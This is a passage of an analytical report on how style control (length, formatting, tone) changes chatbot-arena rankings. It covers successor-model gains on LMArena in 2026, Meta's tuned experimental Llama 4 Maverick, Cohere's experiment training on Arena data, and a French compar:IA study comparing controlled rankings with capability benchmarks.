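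LMArena also officially launched a new interface that month, on 27 May, so a model's published score could change that spring for two unrelated reasons. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, a post released with 140,000 conversations in July 2025, examines votes from 17 April to 25 July and compares the old and new interfaces.

The style coefficients were "fairly stable" over time. Chen and colleagues' coefficient for length, 0.238, is close to the 0.249 that LMSYS estimated eight months earlier, even though the newer regression included extra features that could have absorbed part of the effect of length. If voters reward extra length about as much in 2025 as in 2024, then a larger correction to a new model's lead over its predecessor mostly reflects a larger change in how the new model writes.

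Hard prompts and coding questions became substantially more common, making up 37% and 26% of prompts under the new interface (a prompt can belong to both categories). A successor trained mainly to write better code would therefore gain more on Arena in July 2025 than it would have a year earlier.

A less obvious change in the new interface is how it handles follow-up questions. After voting, a user can continue the conversation, and the site draws two new models. Both receive the winning answer from the previous round as part of their context. After a tie, each receives the previous answer from its own side of the screen. About 30% of votes in the new data come from these later rounds, and one conversation went on for 118 votes.

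When LMArena included these later rounds, the style-controlled scores of all Gemini models fell, as did those of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. The scores of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick rose notably. ChatGPT-4o's win rate hardly depended on the round. The gap between GPT-4.1 and ChatGPT-4o could therefore change even if both models and their writing styles stayed the same.

Part of the explanation seems to be which model wrote the text that a chatbot has to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost much less ground in the second round when the previous winner was also a Gemini model. The same test gave mixed results for OpenAI's models.

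LMArena made scores from different dates comparable by fixing one old open model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114 points and measuring all other models relative to it. This method assumes that Mixtral performs equally well on whatever people ask. If the questions get harder and Mixtral performs poorly on them, every stronger model's score rises. Gains between two models in the same fit are not affected. Outsiders can calculate gains with and without style control for any pair of models in the released data, because each vote includes the counts needed to fit both regressions.

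### Scale AI's voters

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) provides a comparison with Chatbot Arena, using votes from people chatting with a model in Scale AI's own application, which occasionally showed them a second model's answer and asked them to choose. These voters also favored longer answers. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Controlling for length, markdown and loading time moved Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose answers were among the longest, from 1st to 4th, and GPT-5 Chat from 2nd to 1st. Two newer models still clearly lead their predecessors after these controls. GPT-5 Chat leads GPT-4.1 by 44 points and Claude Opus 4.1 leads Claude Opus 4 by 28, each with a margin of error of roughly 10. The controls narrow the first gap from three places to two and the second from four places to one, though ranks exaggerate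 such changes. Voters preferred slower answers, and Scale AI suspects that people take a longer wait as a sign of deeper thought. But if a model is slower because it is working through the problem, and its answer is better as a result, controlling for loading time removes some of the improvement.

### Successor pairs in November 2026

The gains at the top of Arena's controlled leaderboard are now much smaller. The table below uses the scores Arena (2026) displayed on 18 November 2026. The 95% margins come from a slightly earlier version of the list, matched by company, price and score. The margin on each gain assumes the two models' errors are independent.

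| Successor pair | Style-controlled scores | Controlled gain | Approximate margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 → Claude Opus 4.7 | 1,503 → 1,501 | −2 | ±5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 → Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,501 → 1,507 | +6 | ±7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 → Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,503 → 1,507 | +4 | ±7 |
| Claude Fable 5 → Claude Fable 5.1 | 1,504 → 1,502 | −2 | ±6 |
| Gemini 4 Argon → Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,521 → 1,526 | +5 | ±11 |

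All five gains are within their margins of error. Claude Opus 4.6 joined the text leaderboard in February 2026 and Opus 5.5 in September, with three other Opus releases in between. By this measure, voters would pick Opus 5.5's answer over Opus 4.6's about 50.6% of the time if both models wrote in the same style. Even at the upper end of the margin, a lead of 11 points, they would pick it less than 52% of the time. Two of the releases in between, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, are not in the top ten, although the older Opus 4.6 and 4.7 are.

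The Fable comparison is not exact because Arena lists Fable 5 at its "high" setting and Fable 5.1 at "max", and these settings control how much a model reasons before it answers. Argon and Carbon are both Gemini 4 models with the same price, and Carbon came later, but it may not be a replacement for Argon in the way that Opus 5.5 is for Opus 5.

There are three possible explanations for why seven months of work on Opus produced so little gain. Arena heads this leaderboard with the question "Which model is the best at everyday chat?", and the models may no longer differ much in everyday chat. Anthropic may have put most of its effort into long coding tasks and other agent work, for which Arena opened a separate leaderboard in June 2026. Voters may also be unable to tell two very good answers apart. Finally, the better answers may come with changes in style, and the regression may subtract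 too much for them. The controlled scores alone cannot show which explanation is right.

They also do not reveal the raw gains, which could be larger or smaller. The table therefore has no column for the surviving share.

### Too few votes for small gains

Small gains are hard to measure because models are replaced before they collect enough votes. By mid-November, Opus 4.6 had about 84,000 votes and a margin of error of 3 points, while Opus 5.5 had about 16,000 votes and a margin of 6. According to Arena's changelog, new versions of Opus reached the text leaderboard every seven to ten weeks between February and September. If each version collects votes at the same rate as Opus 5.5, the margin of error on its gain over the previous version is still about 7 points when its successor arrives. Arena's margins have also been wider since July 2025, when it changed its weighting so that rarer battles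 count for more.

The scores of very new models are especially unstable. Gemini 4 Neon scored 1,518 on 18 November with its reasoning set to "high". Four days later, Arena listed it at 1,512 with reasoning set to "xHigh". The new setting or the additional votes may have caused the 6-point drop, which is as large as the largest Claude gain in the table. Since September 2025, Arena has labelled a score "preliminary" if the model first competed anonymously, and it removes the label once the model has received enough votes after its public release.

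### A rough comparison with the raw scores

The next table makes a rough comparison, for a few models, between gaps in Arena's raw ranking from earlier in the autumn, before Carbon arrived, and the same gaps in its controlled ranking from mid-November. In the raw ranking, Gemini 4 Argon had 1,526 points, Claude Opus 5.5 had 1,516 and Meta's Muse Wonder had 1,501. These flagships can be identified by price and company. The older, cheaper models can be identified only by price, in dollars per million input tokens, so their matches are likely but not certain.

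| Gap | Raw, earlier in the autumn | Controlled, mid-November |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon over Google's $0.75 model | 28 ± 8 | 25 ± 6 |
| Muse Wonder over Meta's $1.25 model | 10 ± 9 | 14 ± 8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 over Muse Wonder | 15 ± 11 | −4 ± 8 |

The first two rows each compare a company's flagship with a cheaper model that was already on the site, so they are close to successor pairs but not true ones. Taken at face value, about nine tenths of Google's gap survives and Meta's gap grows. But the margins of error are so wide that the surviving share for Google could be anywhere from about half to well over the whole gap. Each flagship's vote count also grew by at least half between the two dates, which adds further uncertainty.

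The third row compares models from different companies, and its gap changes more than those in the other two rows. Opus 5.5 was ahead of Muse Wonder on raw votes and slightly behind it after control. If this is mostly an effect of style, Claude's style has changed a lot since 2024, when control helped Anthropic's models and hurt many of their rivals.

The raw ranking gives only a range for Opus 5.5's lead over earlier Opus models. It includes four Anthropic models priced the same as Opus 4.6 and 4.7, with scores from 1,497 to 1,508, so Opus 5.5 led them by 8 to 19 points. Its controlled leads over Opus 4.6 and 4.7 are 4 and 6 points. Smaller controlled leads are expected if part of the raw gain came from style, but the evidence is weak because each of these leads has a margin of error of 7 or 8 points.

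None of these comparisons includes OpenAI because it has no model in the top ten of either ranking. Arena added GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship, to the text leaderboard on 11 September. The best open-weight model in the raw ranking is Xiaomi's, in 11th place with 1,491 points and a margin of 9, and its predecessor ranks lower.

Calculating the exact share of any of these families' gains that survives style control would require Arena's public dataset of past leaderboards. The dataset has a "latest" file for each of its raw and style-controlled series, but the two files can be from different dates, so a share calculated from them may be wrong. In *Text style control is out of sync*, a discussion on the dataset's page, the user andreferretti pointed out that Gemini 3.5 Flash was in the website's top ten but missing from the data. A maintainer updated the file by hand and promised to look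 into the automatic updates. The full history is safer because every entry has a date.

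## Llama 4 Maverick and training for the leaderboard

A new model usually differs from its predecessor in size, training data and writing style, so it is hard to attribute a gain in votes to any one of them. In April 2025, Meta put two versions of Llama 4 Maverick in front of Arena's voters within about a week. Meta said it had tuned only one for the leaderboard, so the gap between their scores is close to a controlled measurement of how many points such tuning can add.

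### One name, two models

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, on the first weekend of April. The launch text, which Willison (2025) quoted on his blog, listed an LMArena score of 1,417 for "an experimental chat version", which put it second behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The downloadable model was a different one. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*, several testers found that Maverick performed very differently on other platforms, even with the system prompt (the standing instructions) that Meta recommended.

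In a statement on 8 April, which Willison also reproduces, LMArena said that Meta's interpretation of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the battles, promised to add the downloadable version and said it would update its policies to keep evaluations fair and reproducible. According to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*, it also decided to score only the unmodified Maverick from then on.

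The Verge Today's *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming* quotes an email from Meta spokesperson Ashley Gabriel, who replied that "we experiment with all types of custom variants". She called the entry a chat-optimised version that also did well on LMArena. Meta could defend the entry under LMArena's rules, which heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out did not specifically forbid customised versions. The entry's name also included "Experimental", although Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* notes that many users took its score to describe the public release.

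Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was blunter in a podcast interview that Willison excerpted on 1 May. He said it was "relatively easy for our team to tune a version" that could be near the top of the leaderboard, and that the released model "has no tuning for that at all".

LMArena's response addressed the mismatch between the model it had tested and the one people could use, but it did not rule out tuning models for voters. If Meta had released the experimental version to the public, its score of 1,417 could have stayed on the leaderboard.

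### How much of the gain came from the customised version

LMArena added the released version within days, and by 11 April it ranked 32nd. The table lists both versions alongside Meta's earlier models. The earlier models' figures come from a copy of the leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. The copy was made shortly before Llama 4 came out.

| Model | Raw score | Raw rank | Style-controlled rank |
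|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1,206 | 73 | 68 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1,248 | 54 | 59 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1,268 | 36 | 23 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,257 | 47 | 38 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, released | about 1,275 (estimate) | 32 | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick, experimental | 1,417 | 2 | 5 |

The released version's score is an estimate from its rank. In the earlier copy, models ranked 32nd or 33rd scored between 1,268 and 1,275. A few strong new models had since moved lower-scoring models down the ranking, so 32nd place in April could also mean a score in the low 1,280s. An estimate of 1,275, give or take 10 points, covers this range.

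The scores come from different days, but the scale barely changed that spring. Grok 3 scored 1,404 in the earlier copy and 1,402 in a leaderboard Willison captured on 17 April, and GPT-4.5 scored 1,398 in both.

Maverick's natural predecessor is Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model of the previous generation. The experimental Maverick led it by 149 points, enough to win 70% of battles. The released Maverick led it by about 7 points, enough to win 51%. So about 142 of the 149 points, or 95% of the apparent gain, came from a model that the public never received. Given the error in the estimate, that share could be anywhere from roughly 89% to 100%. The share is also about 89% when the baseline is Llama 3.3 70B, a newer but smaller model.

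The released Maverick was better than its predecessor on other measures. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* lists a score of 132 for it on Epoch's index of general capability, against 128 for an open model that Meta released on 23 July 2024, the day Llama 3.1 came out. Maverick solved 73% of a set of hard competition mathematics problems, and the older model solved 50%. Arena's voters hardly rewarded this improvement, perhaps because few of them ask competition mathematics questions, but a change in how the model chats raised its Arena score by about 140 points.

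The comparison is not a true experiment because only Meta knows everything that differed between the two versions. The evidence that tuning for voters was the main difference comes from Zuckerberg's remark and LMArena's description. But Meta has little reason to invent an account that makes its launch figure look worse.

### Could it have been luck?

Meta may have picked the experimental version from many candidates. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 private Meta models in Arena in March 2025, using battles they scraped from the site. If a company tests many variants and publishes only the best score, that score partly reflects luck, because drawing generous voters helps a variant come out on top.

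The size of this effect is disputed. In one simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 variants raises the best score by about 50 points, though a summary elsewhere in the paper gives about 100 points for only 10 variants. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that these numbers depend on a spread between variants that the researchers chose arbitrarily. LMArena estimates the boost at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it shrinks to zero as new votes come in.

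LMArena's figure looks about right for the effect of luck alone. A model with some 3,000 votes had a 95% margin of error of 10 to 13 points that April, which implies a standard error of about 6. The luckiest of 27 equally good variants would typically score two standard errors, or 12 points, above its true score. That is less than a tenth of the gap between the two versions of Maverick.

If the variants differ in quality, however, testing many of them finds the ones that voters really prefer. Singh and colleagues entered two versions of Cohere's Aya Vision 32B that had done about equally well on internal tests. The two scored 1,097 and 1,059, though part of that difference may be noise, since the margins of error were between 18 and 29 points. LMArena regards this kind of selection as a service because it helps companies find their best models. That is fair if what voters prefer also makes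 a model better. Otherwise, private testing is another way to tune for voters, even without training on their votes.

In its reply, LMArena said that, among other changes, it would state explicitly that every company may test several variants before release. It would also mark a model's score as provisional if the company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, until the released model had collected 2,000 fresh votes. Fresh votes remove the effect of luck from a score, but not the effect of tuning.

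### How the answers differed

The Decoder suggests that Meta may have optimised the experimental version for human evaluators, with detailed, well-structured answers and clear formatting. In the battles, that version also wrote expressive answers full of emojis, and Digital Watch reports that users quickly noticed that the released version did not.

Surge AI, which sells training data and has an interest in criticising free public votes, gives an extreme example. When asked what time it was, the experimental version listed several bulleted options with bold text and emojis, without answering. A chatbot without a clock can't tell the time, so it should have said that in one short sentence.

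In a study of tone published the same month, Chen and colleagues print a sample "very positive" answer without naming the model that wrote it. A user asks which actor owned a Doberman called Kirk. The answer calls this "a very specific and delightful question", names James Dean, tells many anecdotes about the actor and his dog, and ends with more emojis and a wish for happy fact-hunting. LMSYS's regression would account for the answer's length and its list of extra facts, but it has no variable for the compliment, the emojis or the cheerful ending.

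### How much style control removed

The Decoder reports that the experimental Maverick fell from second place to fifth when the ranking controlled for the four style features. The two ranks allow a rough estimate of how many points it lost.

In early April, a model in fifth place on raw votes would have had about 1,380 points. If style control left the gaps among the leading models about the same, the experimental version lost about 40 points relative to them. The first section's formula gives the same loss for a model whose answers are about 1.8 times as long as its rivals', which is a plausible ratio. By this estimate, style control removed about 40 of the 142 points between the two Mavericks and left about 100. The true reduction may be larger, because some of the leading models also relied on length and formatting and would have lost points.

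The control very probably did not remove the whole gap. If it had, the released version would also have ranked near fifth after control, 27 places above its raw rank. In the earlier leaderboard copy, the largest rise among roughly the top 75 models was 22 places, by Claude 3.5 Haiku. The length coefficient supports the same conclusion. With the standard deviation of 0.3 assumed earlier, length alone could account for 142 points only if the experimental version's answers were more than a hundred times as long as the released version's.

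The control worked much better on another customised Llama. NVIDIA's retrained Llama 3.1 70B gained 20 points over Meta's version, which moved it from 54th to 33rd on raw votes. After control, the two were only five places apart, at 59th and 54th. Most of NVIDIA's gain apparently came from features the regression counts. Meta's tuning of Maverick either changed more than length and markdown or changed them in ways the regression measures poorly.

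Tone may explain part of the remainder, but at most 20 to 30 points, based on the coefficients that Chen and colleagues estimated (see the previous section). If about 100 points remained after controlling for the four style features, at least 70 would remain after also controlling for tone.

Those points could reflect forms of appeal that nobody has counted, such as flattery, jokes or an air of confidence. They could also reflect better conversation, since some people visit a chatbot site to chat, and for them a livelier answer is a better one. Meta's decision to release the version without the tuning is some evidence against this second reading, because Zuckerberg said that the company follows what people want and do in its own products rather than Arena scores.

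### An experiment with Arena data

Singh and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the difference in training is known. Several of them work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and had complained to its organisers, so they were not neutral, but the design is simple enough to judge on its own. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter base model from Cohere's Command family three times, each for 1,300 steps of 128 examples, changing only the mixture of examples. Data from Arena battles made up none of the first mixture, 30% of the second and 70% of the third. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual text.

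They then tested each model on the 500 English prompts of Arena-Hard, a benchmark Arena's researchers built from difficult user prompts. GPT-4o compared every answer with one from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a Meta model of similar size. To check general knowledge, the team used MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam in subjects from law to physics.

| Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
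|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112%. That is a gain of 1.18 in log-odds, or about 204 points on Arena's scale, and three quarters of it came with the first 30% of Arena data. The team did not tune the training settings, so a company that did could probably gain more.

Part of the advantage may come from training on prompts that later reappear. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025, or 9% counting close paraphrases.

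MMLU scores fell slightly, and the researchers conclude that the gains are highly specific to Arena and do not generalise. The table supports only the weaker claim that a large gain in preference can occur without any gain in knowledge. The drop of 0.6 points at 70% is about the size of the sampling error on an exam of some 14,000 questions, and the larger drop came with less Arena data. A model also learns most of its factual knowledge before fine-tuning, so almost any change in the fine-tuning mixture would barely change its MMLU score. The results can't show whether the answers to the 500 prompts became more useful or just more pleasing, and the win rates aren't adjusted for length or formatting.

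LMArena objected to the 112% figure because Arena-Hard is a fixed set of 500 prompts scored by an AI judge, with no human votes, and called it "not representative of Chatbot Arena". The objection is reasonable, but Arena's own researchers had promoted Arena-Hard because its rankings agreed with Arena's, and Singh and colleagues chose it for that reason, citing a correlation of 98.6%. Still, a correlation across models trained in many different ways may not hold for a model trained on prompts like the benchmark's. The AI judge may have rated the new answers far higher than people would have.

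This experiment has no human votes, which the two Mavericks do have, but its training mixture is known, whereas Meta never disclosed Maverick's. Singh and colleagues could have had both human votes and a known mixture if they had entered their three fine-tuned models in Arena, as they did with the versions of Aya Vision.

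## The French Compar:IA arena and its check against capability benchmarks

The experiment with Arena data compared a gain in preference with an exam score, but only for three versions of one small model. A French study has since made a similar comparison for dozens of released models. It tested whether controlling for style brings a ranking based on votes closer to the results of benchmarks that don't use votes. If so, the part of a gain that survives control is better evidence of ability than the raw gain.

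The votes come from compar:IA, an arena that the French Ministry of Culture runs with the government's digital directorate. It opened to the public in October 2024, and its battles work much as Arena's do. *compar:IA* (2026), the platform's own paper, reports that the platform had collected more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes by 7 February 2026, and that about 89% of the data was in French.

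Compar:IA's first ranking, in November 2025, looked odd to people who follow benchmarks. It put Mistral Medium 3.1, a mid-range model from the French company Mistral, first and OpenAI's GPT-5 30th. The French technology site LeBigData noted in *La France dévoile son classement des IA... et c'est du gros bullshit* that the top three models were all light versions built for speed, and that nobody knows who the voters are. Compar:IA warns on its ranking page, *From votes to a leaderboard*, that the scores reflect users' preferences and not the accuracy of the answers.

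*What Wins a Vote?*, a preprint by Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent dated 30 September 2026, tests how much style matters in 137,293 French-language votes. Zilinskas works for compar:IA, so he has a stake in the platform, but the results do not reflect well on its default ranking.

### How the study measured style

In 15,357 of the conversations, or 11%, the user kept chatting after voting. Counting the bold passages in a whole conversation would include text that the voter had not yet seen, so Zilinskas and colleagues cut every conversation off at the vote. They also removed the hidden reasoning that some models write before their visible answer, dropped ties, and kept one vote per conversation.

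Their regression follows LMSYS's but uses the plain difference between two answers' counts instead of the ratio, so the sizes of its coefficients are not comparable with Arena's. They fitted two main versions. The first controls for five formatting features (bold, headers, lists, emojis and code blocks) but not length. The second adds length and seven measures of language (three readability formulas, two measures of vocabulary variety and two of sentence length).

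The formatting version uses 137,113 battles between 116 models. The full version uses 127,092, mainly because 5,891 battles lack a readability score and 4,137 lack a vocabulary measure. The table shows how much the odds of winning change with a difference of one standard deviation. The last column converts the full version's results to points on the usual scale.

| Style feature | Fitted alone | Five formatting features | All 13 features | All 13, in points |
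|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% | 18 |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% | 11 |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% | 3 |
| Emojis | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% | 6 |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% | 4 |
| Answer length | – | – | +8.3% | 14 |
| Vocabulary variety, 50-word window | – | – | +16.8% | 27 |
| Vocabulary variety, whole answer | – | – | −26.3% | −53 |

A 19% increase in the odds turns an even contest into a 54.3% chance of winning, and an 11% increase turns it into 52.6%. Adding length and language to the regression on exactly the same battles lowers the coefficient for bold from +20.4% to +11.0%, so the smaller sample does not explain the drop from 19% to 11%.

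### Why the features are hard to separate

In LMSYS's regression, the coefficient for lists depended heavily on whether length was included, and features overlap in a similar way in the French data. A regression can separate the effects of correlated features only by using answers where they don't occur together, such as a long answer without any bold. When there are few such answers, the separate estimates are unstable. The coefficients for headers and lists each fell by about 60% when the other formatting features were added.

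Length shows the problem best. It had the largest coefficient when Zilinskas and colleagues added it to the formatting features, much as on Arena, but its coefficient shrank to +8.3% once they added the language measures. The likely reason is vocabulary variety, the last row of the table, which is the number of different words in an answer divided by its total number of words. A long answer repeats "the" and "is" more often than a short one, so the ratio falls with length whatever the writer's vocabulary. The −26.3% for vocabulary variety therefore probably reflects, in large part, a preference for longer answers.

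A new model usually differs from its predecessor in bold text, lists and response length all at once. The regression subtracts the combined effect of these features from the new model's gain, so the total matters more than how it is split among them. The total is also more stable than any single coefficient, but it still depends on which features the researchers count as style.

The 50-word measure is the hardest to classify. It is the same ratio computed inside a window that slides along the answer, so it is almost independent of length. Its coefficient is larger than the one for bold. An answer that names particular laws, drugs or places uses more different words than one that stays general, and voters would be right to prefer it. When Zilinskas and colleagues left out capitalised words to roughly exclude names, the coefficient fell only to +13.3%. Without common French function words such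 as articles, it was +11.7%. They accept that technical terms may still explain part of the coefficient, so the full control may be penalising some models for being specific.

None of these features predicts individual votes well. The full regression identifies the winner correctly in 64.2% of the battles the researchers fitted it to, versus 63.5% with formatting alone.

### One coefficient for many kinds of vote

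Each coefficient in the table averages over very different battles. Zilinskas and colleagues split the data at the median length and found that an extra standard deviation of length raised the odds of winning by 44.6% in battles with short answers and by 6.3% in battles with long ones. A newer model whose answers grow from 200 to 400 tokens therefore probably gains more from length than one whose answers grow from 1,000 to 1,200. A single coefficient on the plain difference in length subtracts the same amount from both, so LMSYS's ratio handles this case better.

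The averages also combine different results for weak and strong models. Lists were associated with 13.8% higher odds of winning in battles between low-ranked models, but 5.4% lower odds in battles between top models. Zilinskas and colleagues give no margins of error for these figures, so the difference may be noise. If it is real, the usual correction lowers a new flagship model's score for lists that did not help it.

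The bonus for bold text ranged from 15% for questions about education to 64% for questions about politics and government, though the smaller subjects have wide margins. For translation requests, the estimate was −11.8%, with a margin that includes zero. Code blocks helped in coding tasks and hurt in writing tasks, which probably explains why their average in the formatting version is close to zero. The task splits are exploratory because the researchers sorted prompts with keyword rules that nobody has validated, and about a third of the prompts fell into "other".

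The largest difference is between short and long conversations. Users of compar:IA can ask the same two models several questions before voting, and 11.3% of the votes came after more than one question.

| Style feature | Formatting only, one turn | Formatting only, several turns | All features, one turn | All features, several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +30.1% | +7.4% | +15.8% | +3.1% |
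| Headers | +11.1% | +6.8% | +8.6% | +3.5% |
| Lists | +9.0% | +7.8% | – | – |
| Code blocks | +5.0% | +0.8% | – | – |
| Emojis | +2.4% | +6.0% | – | – |
| Answer length | – | – | +10.9% | +7.7% |
| Vocabulary variety, 50-word window | – | – | +16.2% | +13.7% |

(The one-turn figure for bold is higher than the +19.0% above partly because this regression caps extreme differences.)

Bold loses about three quarters of its association with winning, while the associations for length and vocabulary variety barely change. Zilinskas and colleagues suggest that bold type is a signpost that helps a reader find the main points of a first answer, and that it counts for less once the reader has seen how each model follows instructions and takes corrections. They cite a meta-analysis by Schneider and colleagues of 103 studies with 12,201 participants, in which such signposts helped people learn from teaching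 material. But Schneider and colleagues did not find that signposts matter less to people who already know more, so applying the research to voters in this way is the French team's own inference.

The pattern is not evidence that longer conversations make people discount formatting, because users decide for themselves whether to continue. Voters who are swayed by a well-laid-out answer may vote straight away, while others ask another question. Bold text would then seem to influence votes less in longer conversations, even if nobody had changed their mind about it. Allowing the effect of formatting to differ by subject left the pattern almost unchanged, but that cannot rule out this kind of sorting.

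The study may also find a smaller effect per bold passage because it adds up bold passages over all turns, so the gaps between two models grow with the conversation. If later bold passages impress voters less than early ones, the average effect per passage would shrink. But this can't fully explain the drop, since length is added up in the same way and its coefficient fell much less.

### How the ranking moves

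The raw and formatting-controlled scores of the 116 models correlate at 0.985, where 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship. Switching between the two rankings changes which model is the favourite in only 5.3% of the battles, but some models still move many places. The table gives the study's own ranks under formatting control and, where Zilinskas and colleagues report it, the number of places each model gained or lost when they controlled for everything.

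| Model | Raw rank | Formatting-controlled rank | Places moved, full control |
|---|---|---|---|
| mistral-medium-2508 | 2 | 15 | – |
| mistral-large-2512 | 3 | 24 | −33 |
| mistral-small-2603 | 9 | 33 | −35 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 37 | 56 | −48 |
| gpt-5.3 | 45 | 27 | +43 |
| o4-mini | 76 | 63 | +28 |

The correlation can be 0.985 even though a model falls 21 places, because the scores are unevenly spread. On the raw leaderboard that compar:IA published on 16 June 2026, the best and worst models are 480 points apart, and that range largely determines the correlation. But the models in 10th and 27th place are only 24 points apart. Voters would prefer the higher one about 53% of the time, so a model can drop those 17 places without becoming noticeably less popular.

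Still, formatting control changed 87 of the 116 scores by a statistically significant amount. The full adjustment moves 36 models by ten places or more and lowers the correlation with the raw scores to 0.931. Formatting control alone also has a stronger effect on this smaller set of battles, where the researchers capped extreme differences, and lowers the correlation to 0.967. A technical choice like this cap can evidently change how much style control lowers a model's score.

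The models whose scores fall under style control use a lot of formatting. Across all models, average formatting and the change in score correlate at −0.98, which shows that the regression does what its designers intended. The correlation doesn't show whether formatting made the answers better, because it would be the same either way.

The public leaderboard uses different data and different controls, so its ranks should be listed separately. When Zilinskas and colleagues checked it on 27 July 2026, it controlled for length and formatting by default, with a switch to show the raw ranking. With the controls on, GPT-5.3 rose from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium fell from 2nd to 28th. Zilinskas and colleagues don't consider this validation of the controls, because the belief that GPT-5.3 should lead comes from outside the leaderboard, and some results remained strange. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a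 small and cheap Google model, was 4th in both rankings, while the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 15th to 27th.

### Successors from Anthropic and Mistral

Zilinskas and colleagues report ranks for individual models but no scores, so exact gains can't be calculated from their tables. Substituting scores from the June leaderboard gives a rough estimate, but the leaderboard uses all votes and reactions, while the study uses only decisive votes in French. The estimate also relies on matching scores to models by maker and release month.

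Anthropic's model of October 2024, evidently the second version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, has a raw score of 935. Its model of February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, has 1,045. With that lead of 110 points, the newer model would be expected to win 65% of battles against the older one. Under full control, the older model rises by 34 places and the newer one by 28. One place corresponds to 2 to 2.5 points in their parts of the June ranking, so the rises come to perhaps 85 and 60 points. That leaves a gain of about 85 points, or roughly three quarters of the raw gain. The exact share is unknown, but most of the gain survives because the two models rise by similar amounts.

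Mistral's releases depend more on formatting. A 24-billion-parameter Mistral model from January 2025, apparently an earlier Mistral Small, has 955 points in June, and the Mistral Small of March 2026 has 1,104. Controlling for formatting lowers the newer model by 24 places, or about 50 points at June's spacing between ranks. If the older model's position didn't change, about two thirds of the 149-point gain survives. But the older model could have moved by up to 13 places, since it isn't among the study's largest movers, so the surviving share could be anywhere from about 40% to nearly 100%.

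Mistral Large of December 2025 came out four months after Mistral Medium. It ranked one place behind Medium on raw votes and nine places behind under formatting control, so there was no raw gain for the control to shrink. The three Mistral models in the table drop 13, 21 and 24 places under the control, in order of release. This would fit a company whose models format more with each release, but there are only three models and they differ in size.

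### Agreement with capability benchmarks

This shows that control changes the ranking, but not whether the new ranking is a better guide to ability. To examine that, Zilinskas and colleagues compared three rankings (raw, formatting-controlled and fully controlled) with seven outside measures.

Their main benchmark is the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's measure of general capability. The others are narrower. GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level science, FrontierMath tests advanced mathematics, and ARC-AGI-2 uses abstract puzzles. LiveBench is a mixed test whose makers try to keep its questions out of training data. SciCode and Aider Polyglot test programming. The researchers matched only identical versions of a model and required at least ten matches, which excluded SWE-bench Verified, another coding benchmark. The figures are Spearman correlations. The last column gives the 95% margin for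 the change due to formatting control.

| Benchmark | Models | Raw | Formatting-controlled | Fully controlled | Margin for formatting control's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 | −0.079 to +0.054 |
| GPQA Diamond | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 | −0.063 to +0.035 |
| FrontierMath | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 | −0.223 to 0.000 |
| LiveBench | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 | −0.485 to +0.097 |
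| ARC-AGI-2 | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 | −0.367 to +0.209 |
| SciCode | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 | −0.149 to +0.073 |
| Aider Polyglot | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 | −0.314 to +0.199 |

Formatting control lowers the measured agreement with all seven benchmarks, which is disappointing if the control is meant to reveal the models' true ability. Each change's margin of error includes zero, although the one for FrontierMath only just does, so the data do not prove that control reduces agreement. On the Epoch index, the upper end of the margin is an improvement of about 0.05. For the five benchmarks with 17 models or fewer, the margins are mostly too wide to show much.

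Seven falls out of seven is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the comparisons are not independent. They use the same votes and many of the same models, and a model that does well at graduate-level science tends to do well at mathematics too. Seven falls are therefore more likely to happen by chance than seven independent coin tosses all landing on one chosen side, which has a probability of less than 1%.

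The full control lowers the correlation with six of the seven benchmarks. On the Epoch index, it changes the correlation by −0.081, with a margin from −0.199 to +0.005. Length and vocabulary may well reflect real quality, which the full control would then remove.

But removing a real bias can also lower the correlation with benchmarks. Newer models tend to be more capable and to use more formatting. If voters reward bold type for no good reason, that bias happens to favour the more capable models, and the raw ranking agrees with the benchmarks more closely than it would without the bias. Zilinskas and colleagues find that models with more formatting have higher raw scores, with a correlation of 0.60, but this fits both explanations. So the test does not support the idea that style control improves the measurement of capability, and it cannot show whether the control removed bias or quality.

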